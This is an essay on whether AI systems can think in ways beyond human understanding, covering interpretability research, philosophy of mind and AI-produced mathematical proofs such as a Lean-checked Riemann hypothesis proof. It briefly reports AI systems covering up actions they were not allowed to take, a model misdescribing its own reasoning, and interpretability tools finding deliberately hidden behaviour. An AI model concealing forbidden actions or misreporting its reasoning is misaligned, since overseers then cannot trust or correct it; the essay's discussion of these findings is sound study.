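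By these measures, bigger and better models looked more alike. Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this similarity was real in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. A pair of 12-layer models offers 144 comparisons and a pair of 48-layer models offers 2,304, so the bigger pair has more chances to score well by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a beagle might be paired with the other's representation of a ferry, and measured how high the scores went by chance.

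According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the trend in measures of the whole arrangement, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. As models grew larger, they agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim "Aristotelian", after Plato's pupil Aristotle.

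Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the wider trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so it remains unclear whether models are converging on the same overall arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no agreement about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical inference from similar models to a single underlying reality, because the similarity may partly reflect accidental correlations in data.

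A simpler reason for caution about human-like concepts is that models can agree with each other without agreeing with us. An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another with a different design, and Ilyas and colleagues explain this by saying that both have learned the same fragile features, which people can't see. In their experiment, the original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the "mislabelled" pictures.

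A better test also compares models with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out the prediction that, if brains also recover the shared structure, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like recordings of brain activity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* counts similarity to the human brain as part of the evidence for convergence. But agreeing on which concepts are similar is only a limited likeness. A child and a vet would both put beagles near terriers, though the vet's concept of a beagle contains much that the child's doesn't.

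### Natural abstractions

According to the researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, very different minds might arrive at the same concepts because the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others. A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but their individual positions have almost no effect on anything across the room. Temperature and pressure carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. Any mind with limited memory, human or not, would therefore find something like temperature and pressure useful for predicting the balloon's effects.

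Wentworth and David Lorell have formalized part of this mathematically. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. Once you know the coin's bias, the first 500 flips don't help you predict the last 500, and you can estimate the bias well from either half alone. A quantity with both properties is called a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two minds make the same predictions, and one has a concept with these properties, then anything the other uses to explain the connection between the two halves must contain the same information, at least approximately.

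The proof applies only where such a quantity exists. Temperature is a good candidate, but "fairness" and "good taste" are much less certain, because they may depend more on human interests than on the structure of the world. The theorem also requires both minds to make the same predictions, and KataGo's predictions differed greatly from a person's in the positions where it lacked the concept of a ring.

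A stronger mind might also need concepts that people have never needed. Researchers have already extracted some concepts from a chess program and taught them to grandmasters, so people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts.

### Inside a language model

Interpretability research looks directly inside a network for concepts and methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model combines the two results to get 95.

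When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and so on. People explain addition this way in the text the model learned from, but the researchers found a different method inside the model.

Here the AI uses familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. Anyone can follow the ideas "about 92" and "ends in 5", and a person could do the sum this way. People also give false reports of their own reasoning. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Still, an AI's account of its own reasoning is clearly not enough to tell us how it reasons.

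One sum is a very small part of what a model does, and for years most researchers doubted that they could interpret much more. The network's individual calculating units, called *neurons*, can be hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

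In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. Other odd mixtures seem to arise as a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

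Neurons can have positive or negative activity, and Cammarata counts each direction separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these directions have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. One direction responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as "one job".

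Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. They describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The two triggers seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

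A plausible description can be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations even for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A description should therefore predict something new. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge read descriptions of neurons and predict whether each neuron would fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions are about something real, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

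Knowing what each part of a model does is also much less than knowing how the parts work together. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied and make the model's predictions only 2.9% worse, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow a calculation involving 286,000 neurons by reading a label for each one, even if every label is accurate.

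Critics of the essay make a similar point. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because Hilton was describing whole models, while Cammarata was describing single neurons.

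Neuron descriptions already have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

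### Human text and different hardware

A model trained on human writing needs human concepts to predict it well, and the *Titanic* neuron is evidence that models learn some of them. But the model doesn't have to think like a human, because text mostly records what people concluded and much less of how their brains got there. "36 + 59 = 95" looks the same whatever method the writer used, so training rewards any method that produces the right characters. The model also has to continue recipes, court judgments and computer programs by millions of different people, which none of those people had to do.

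Training on text should therefore give a model familiar concepts and a familiar manner, but put much less pressure on its internal processes to be familiar. Reinforcement learning may weaken that pressure further, because it can reward a correct answer however the model reached it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, worries that reading what models write will reveal less and less of what they are thinking.

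A machine made of silicon need not think in an alien way. Hardware affects which methods are easy to use, since a computer can hold two novels in view at once while a person struggles to hold a telephone number. But it doesn't dictate the method, and the same program can run on very different chips. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to use different methods because its architecture is so unlike a brain. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals that use different kinds of wing. But every wing has to produce lift, which limits how different the solutions can be, so the comparison also supports expecting some similarity.

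The Go and image experiments suggest that training can matter more than design. A vision transformer trained by self-play had the same blind spot as KataGo, and classifiers with different designs learned the same features, invisible to people, from the same pictures. But all of these systems are artificial neural networks, which are much more like one another than like a brain. Nobody has been able to train a brain and a machine on exactly the same experience and compare the results.

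We can't tell much about an AI's goals from the text or the hardware. KataGo's goal is ordinary even when its play is bizarre. Language models are trained on descriptions of nearly every motive people have written about, including the bad ones, and can imitate most of them. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. So far, the clearest cases of AI misbehaviour resemble what a dishonest employee might do more than the behaviour of an exotic mind. But as Yudkowsky's map illustrates, future systems could have motives that nobody would recognise.

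## Are there things only a greater mind could understand?

KataGo's blind spot was a surprise, but an expert worked it out by studying some games, and anyone can follow Claude's odd way of adding once someone describes it. Philosophers disagree about whether people could learn to understand whatever any other mind understands, or whether some truths would stay out of reach even if a far cleverer mind taught them patiently. Much of the disagreement comes from using "understand" in different senses. A person may be able to check a result but not explain it, so an argument about one level of understanding may not apply to another.

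### Dogs, children and superior beings

The most familiar argument for limits to human understanding is an analogy with other animals. The New York Review of Books, in its review of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), compares people with a dog that cannot understand calculus. A more advanced physics may likewise need concepts that people cannot grasp.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines Bostrom's term as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, distinguishes it from a *speed superintelligence*, which does what a human mind can do, only faster, and a *collective superintelligence*, which consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A chimpanzee that thought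 a million times faster would still not discover algebra. Bostrom also compares people with and without a particular mental ability. Someone who is tone-deaf, for example, does not come to recognise a melody by listening for longer.

Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all of them could achieve the same things, even if they can't all do so directly. The same may be true of people. If we built a mind that understood the more advanced physics, we could use its results, though we still might not understand them.

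The animal comparison shows that minds can have limits they know nothing about, but not that human minds have them, because people may have crossed a threshold that dogs and chimpanzees never reached.

Nagel's own argument is harder to answer in this way because it compares people with people. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel imagines people who have the minds of nine-year-olds all their lives. They could never conceive of some things that other adults understand. Similarly, there could be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and they might know truths that we could never conceive of. Nagel thinks that denying this amounts to saying that the universe contains only what human minds can think about, which he finds "crazily self-important".

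Edward replies that Nagel has explained why the idea of such limits is natural, but has not answered the philosophers who give reasons for rejecting it. He then clarifies the idea with an example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns because the other can force checkmate in four moves. Both players try to explain why, and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot understand. The child already has every concept in the explanation, such as "king", "move" and "checkmate", but can't put them together.

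A greater mind could therefore be beyond us because it uses concepts we cannot form, or because it combines familiar concepts in arrangements too complicated for us. The language model calculation that involves 286,000 neurons could be an example of the second, even if every neuron had an accurate label. In both cases, people could not explain why a result holds, but they may still be able to check it.

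### McGinn's cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more precise version of the idea that there are concepts we cannot form. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Armadillos, for example, are cognitively closed to arithmetic, but arithmetic is still real.

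A mind that is unable to understand something may still notice that it needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do. It could watch iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so the physical world would always baffle it.

McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, but he argues that humans cannot form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Our senses show us the brain as an object in space, and no arrangement of matter in space seems able to explain an experience. We can't infer the property from physical observations of the brain either, because explaining those observations requires only more physical properties.

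If McGinn is right, a superintelligence might not understand consciousness either. He says much greater general intelligence would not help our descendants as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He distinguishes *relative* closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from *absolute* closure, where no possible mind could, and leaves open which applies to consciousness. A mind that solved it might have to think about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. An AI that learned its concepts from human writing and cameras could easily inherit our limitation, however intelligent it was.

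Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates being unable to produce a true theory of something with having the true theory but being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Their example of the second is quantum mechanics. Physicists can describe a particle that is in two places at once and use equations to predict its behaviour accurately, even if nobody can picture this. The idea that a solid table is mostly empty space once seemed just as absurd.

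Physicists can check quantum mechanics, follow its mathematics and use it to make predictions, but they may lack part of the third grade of comprehension, a satisfying sense of *why* things are this way. Vlerick and Boudry therefore have a good case that being baffled does not prove we are closed to the true theory.

They are less fair to McGinn's 1989 article, which argues from how people form concepts and not just from how puzzled they feel. But quantum mechanics is a problem for that argument too, because physicists got some of its concepts from mathematics, without having perceived anything similar. McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. If mathematics lets people form concepts in a third way, he needs to show that this third way could never lead to the missing property of the brain, and he doesn't show that.

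### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects such limits on human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks a more intelligent being could differ from us only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with computers. In his view, believing that other minds could understand things ours never could is much like believing in the supernatural.

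Part of the support for this comes from *computational universality*. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads a symbol on a tape, writes another in its place and moves one square left or right, according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other by reading the other machine's rules from the tape and carrying them out. As far as anyone knows, this universal machine can calculate anything that any computer can, although many computers are vastly faster.

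A person with a pencil and enough paper can do everything that Turing's machine does. If a greater mind is a physical process that a computer could simulate, a person could in principle simulate it too, one step at a time. This gives Deutsch an answer to the comparison with dogs. Nobody can teach a dog to follow an arbitrary list of instructions, and on this view the ability to do so is the only threshold, which people have already crossed.

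But even very simple systems can be universal computers. A row of black and white squares can run any program if each square changes colour according to one particular rule based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody thinks the squares understand anything. Deutsch accepts that being an explainer takes more than being a universal computer, so his argument needs a second threshold, for explanation. Turing's proof doesn't show that this threshold exists or that people have passed it.

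Differences between people make an all-or-nothing threshold harder to believe in. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could follow simple rules with a pencil, so they would be universal computers, yet much of physics would be beyond their understanding. Many real adults try hard to learn advanced mathematics and fail. Deutsch could blame bad teaching or lack of interest, which is hard to disprove. But if the ability to understand explanations comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason to think the best human has the highest degree possible.

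### What pencil and paper can't do

A simple calculation shows how little "in principle" can mean in practice. The language model Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters. To produce one word fragment, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each. Suppose a person could do both in ten seconds and never stopped to eat or sleep:

$$32{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 10\ \text{seconds} \approx 10{,}000\ \text{years}$$

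That is the time for a single fragment. A short answer of 400 fragments would take about four million years, and Qwen3-32B is small compared with the best models.

A computer would solve the problem of speed, but the person would then be watching a machine produce an answer, as any chatbot user does. Even someone who lived for four million years and did all the sums by hand might have no idea why the answer was right. If the question and answer were in Chinese, she might not know what they were about. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a similar case, the "Chinese room", to argue that computers don't understand language. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but they can still accept that the *person* doing the sums needn't understand anything.

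A person who simulates a mind can follow its steps, which is the second grade of comprehension. She may still be unable to explain the result, and the simulation lets her predict what the mind will do only if she finishes it before the mind acts.

A greater mind could perhaps write out an explanation in plain English, but it might be too long for one person to take in. At 250 words a minute, a reader would need about six hours for the 87,000 words of rules that Mollick's agents wrote for themselves. A billion words would take 33 years of full-time reading, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of the beginning. A thousand people could divide it up and finish in less than two weeks, but none of them would have read the whole explanation. They might all understand the words but not the explanation, like Edward's child, who knew every word the chess players used.

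Whether this matters depends on how often a shorter explanation exists. A strange example from logic partly supports Deutsch. Let S be a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, and take the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S shorter than a googol symbols", where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. If the sentence were false, it would have a proof in S, so S would prove something false. So if S proves only truths, the sentence is true. S can also prove it, since one could in principle check all the shorter proofs and find that none works, but any proof in S must have at least a googol symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

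Yet a few lines can explain why the sentence is true, because they use an assumption *about* S that S itself doesn't contain. People have often found new ideas that make an impossibly long argument short. But such an idea may not always exist, or may be too complex for a human to grasp.

### Davidson's argument from translation

Nagel and McGinn assume there could be concepts no human could share. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that this makes sense. His paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is about people and languages, but its argument would apply to any speaker, including a machine.

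Davidson links having concepts with having a language. Two speakers have different sets of concepts, or *conceptual schemes*, only if one can't translate the other's language. In the extreme case, where no significant part of the other's language can be translated, he argues that we would have no reason to call it a language.

Davidson thinks we can't explain what an alien conceptual scheme would be by saying, as people often do, that a language organises the world or fits our experience. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, so a language that organises the world must already pick out separate things, as ours does. Saying that a theory fits all possible experience just means that it is true, so an alien scheme would be "largely true but not translatable".

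Davidson objects that we can't apply the idea of truth to a language without translating it. Anyone who knows that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white has already translated it. If none of a language's sentences can be translated, we have no idea what it would mean for any of them to be true.

An intermediary would not help either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian says she can translate Plutonian. Davidson replies that we would have to wonder whether we had understood her correctly.

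Davidson also considers languages we can translate in part. If a friend points at a type of sailing boat called a ketch and calls it a "yawl", he may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word differently. We decide by assuming he is right about most things, which Davidson calls *charity*. We couldn't identify a disagreement without a background of agreement. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

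In *In defence of untranslatability* (1990), the philosopher Howard Sankey answers that understanding a language does not require translating it. Children learn their first language without another to translate it into, and bilingual people don't normally translate in their heads. Untranslatability can also be limited to some of a language's terms. Eighteenth-century chemists spoke of "dephlogisticated air", which has no exact equivalent in modern chemistry, although in some uses it referred to oxygen. A historian can still learn what the chemists meant and explain it in English.

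This is a good objection to Davidson, but it does not support the claim that some minds are incomprehensible. If people could learn an alien language as a child learns English, its concepts would not be beyond them.

A more damaging objection for that purpose is to the assumption that any speaker could in principle interpret any other speaker in any environment. According to Kirk Ludwig, Davidson's conclusion would follow from this assumption, but the assumption is very strong. Nagel's nine-year-olds give a reason to doubt it. They could use Davidson's argument to conclude that adults have no concepts radically different from theirs, but they would be wrong, because adults have the concepts of quantum physics.

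We might have other evidence that a mind was thinking. If a machine's sentences made no sense to anyone but it kept curing diseases, most people would suspect that it knew something. Davidson could reply that its success shows that it is effective, but not what it believes or even that it has beliefs. That seems right, but it would hardly reassure someone who wanted to know whether AI could go beyond human understanding.

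Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it limits only how foreign a mind's *concepts* can be. Edward points out that superior beings could state truths that no English speaker could understand even in a perfect English translation, just as the child couldn't understand the checkmate. Total failure of translation is unlikely with language models, because they learn from human text and share at least some of our concepts. They are much more likely to give an English answer that is too long or intricate for us to follow.

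### Checking an answer without understanding it

People who cannot follow an answer may still be able to tell whether it is correct. *Complexity theory*, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes this idea precise. For example, 79,245,433 is the product of two prime numbers. Someone who divided it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn would find the first factor on the 1,000th division. But someone who was told that the factors are 7,919 and 10,007 could check their product with one multiplication.

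For many problems, finding an answer seems to become far harder than checking one as the problem gets bigger. Most computer scientists think this gap can't always be closed, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. A greater mind could then find answers that people would never have found but could check quickly.

Some claims don't come with anything so easy to check. Listing which point corresponds to which shows that two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, but it is less obvious how to show briefly that two networks are different. In the 1980s computer scientists developed *interactive proofs*, in which a weak *verifier* questions a powerful but untrusted *prover*.

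Suppose network A is a ring of six points, each joined to the next, and network B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has two links. The prover says the networks are different, and the verifier tests this as follows.

1. She secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the six points at random and sends the prover a list of the links under the new names.
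3. The prover says whether the list came from A or B.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and new names.

If the networks are different, a prover who can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they are really the same, the list could equally well have come from either, so even an infinitely clever prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

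Anyone can tell a ring from two triangles, but the verifier's job stays easy even if each network has a million points and she doesn't know how to compare them. After twenty correct answers, she can be almost certain that the networks are different, without having learned any feature that distinguishes them.

This method works for far more than networks. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a fast verifier can test the answer to any problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer would take. Such problems include working out who can force a win in many board games, on boards of any size, as long as the games can't go on too long. With a powerful enough prover, an amateur could in principle become almost certain that a queen sacrifice wins without knowing why.

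Interactive proofs let us check a claim, which is the first grade of comprehension, but they don't give us the third, an explanation of why it is true. Mathematicians have already accepted proofs that computers can check but nobody fully understands.

The method also has practical limits. The prover must be able to solve the problem, which for a full-sized game may take more computing power than anyone will ever have. The verifier has to keep her coin flips secret, since a prover who could see them could answer without comparing the networks. The claim must also be exact, like "these networks are different." Someone who turns "this is a good plan for the city" into an exact claim may leave out what made the plan good or bad.

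### Foreseeing who will win

A person may also be able to predict something about a greater mind without understanding its reasoning well enough to check or explain it. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that superhuman intelligence would make the future extremely hard to foresee. He had run into this problem as a novelist, since a writer could not know exactly what a much smarter character would do without being just as smart.

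Yudkowsky added that this uncertainty is peculiar, in that a beginner can expect the chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose a weak player watching a champion play an amateur could guess even half of the champion's moves, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion, yet the chance that the champion will win might be over 99%.

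Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but knows the car will end up at the airport. That prediction depends on knowing the friend's goal and trusting the friend's skill. If the passenger were wrong about the goal, the friend's skill would make them more likely to end up somewhere else.

The fourth grade of comprehension therefore covers two abilities, predicting what a system will do and predicting what it will achieve. People may still be able to predict what a system will achieve long after they can no longer predict what it will do, but only if they know its goal and its skill has no serious gaps. KataGo lost 97% of games against an opponent that amateurs could beat, although its goal was known and nearly anyone would have predicted that it would win.

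## Cases where AI results outran human understanding

During 2026, AI systems began to produce important mathematical results faster than mathematicians could absorb them. AI abilities are uneven, and mathematics is only one of the strengths, but it is a good field for studying comprehension because people can establish that a result is correct before they understand it. Experts quickly made sense of some of the year's results, but nobody can yet fully explain a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

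### Results that experts absorbed quickly

The *Jacobian conjecture* is about polynomial maps, which turn a point's coordinates into new ones using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. A second polynomial map undoes the first by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

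By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone who knows some calculus can check such a counterexample by computing the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

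In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 square grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder. They therefore reached the second grade of comprehension, which is following the steps.

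The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes about n² steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. In October an Anthropic model produced a proof that the exponent can be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifies and strengthens the argument, bringing the exponent down to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save only about 1% of a trillion steps, so the result matters because it refutes the assumption, not because the method is faster. It is hard to strengthen an argument without some idea of why it works, so the paper is good evidence that Alman and Vassilevska Williams reached the third grade, explaining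 why a result holds.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many there are up to x. It puts the number of primes up to a million at about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much bigger than the square root of x:

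$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad (x \ge 2657)$$

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x. When x is one million, the limit on the right is about 550, and the actual error is 130.

Riemann's own statement concerns the *zeta function*, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is ½.

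Earlier in 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians studied the argument and restated it concisely for experts. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed a new idea and that this result seemed to provide one.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and Lean source code. The code ran to about 17 million lines and also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but he wrote that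 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### How a computer checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines an even number as twice some whole number. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. Each step must cite a definition, a basic rule of logic or a theorem already proved in Lean. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the kernel's check does not depend on how anyone thought of the steps.

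A kernel can therefore check a proof that no one understands just as it checks a textbook exercise, though it takes much longer. Mathematicians had already used such programs to verify proofs too complex for any person to check alone, including the proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that earlier technology had in effect moved mathematics closer to the natural sciences, which accept well-conducted experiments as well as theoretical arguments.

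A successful check can still mislead people. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release.

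1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means?* If a file defined "nontrivial zero" so that nothing counted as one, it would be true but worthless that all nontrivial zeros lie on the line. Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, which experts had already vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
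3. *Does it prove that exact statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. *Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several checkers by different programmers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound. All of them worked from an exported file with no active code in it, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

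Individual mathematicians repeated the work. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland ran similar checks at MIT.

The hypothesis is therefore a theorem, with stronger evidence of correctness than most published theorems have. But the checks give people only the first grade of comprehension. Four days after the release, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

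### From 17 million lines to something readable

Reported lengths for the proof vary widely because they refer to different documents. Alpöge said he released only code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Others have since produced much shorter versions.

| Document | Length | Is it a complete proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's note, 20 November | 4 pages | No, an announcement |
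| Original Lean code, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| Written versions | More than 250,000 pages | Not released |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | No |
| Shortened Lean code, readable edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Shortened Lean code, compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | No |
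| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | No, takes some steps on trust |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the shortened code with Claude. It proves the same theorems as the original in less than 1/200 of the length, and it passed the same kinds of checks. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages, compared with more than 10,000 for the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra.

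Mathematicians can already describe the general plan. A classic way to prove something impossible is to show that it would require a whole number greater than 0 and less than 1. Alpöge's proof uses a far more elaborate version of this idea. It shows that a certain volume must lie between two bounds. The bounds share an enormous main term, which cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. This leaves a limit on how far the number of primes can differ from the expected number.

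Understanding the proof's plan is much easier than understanding why each bound holds. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote in an online chat, quoted by Quanta Magazine, that the proof contains practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with help from Claude and two other AI systems, reduces the key inequality to 13 hypotheses without fully proving any of them. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

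A readable account written by AI may not match the formal proof it is meant to explain. Torres describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two didn't correspond. A reader who follows a clear explanation of the Riemann proof could likewise be following a different argument from the one the kernel checked, and that argument might contain a mistake. The safest accounts will link each paragraph to the code, as Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive atlas of the proof does.

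### A human proof that failed

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the draft was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it for months, and it looked good so far. The next morning, Eve (2026) expressed a common hope that Masullo's proof would let people understand the answer, which was all the AI proof had given them.

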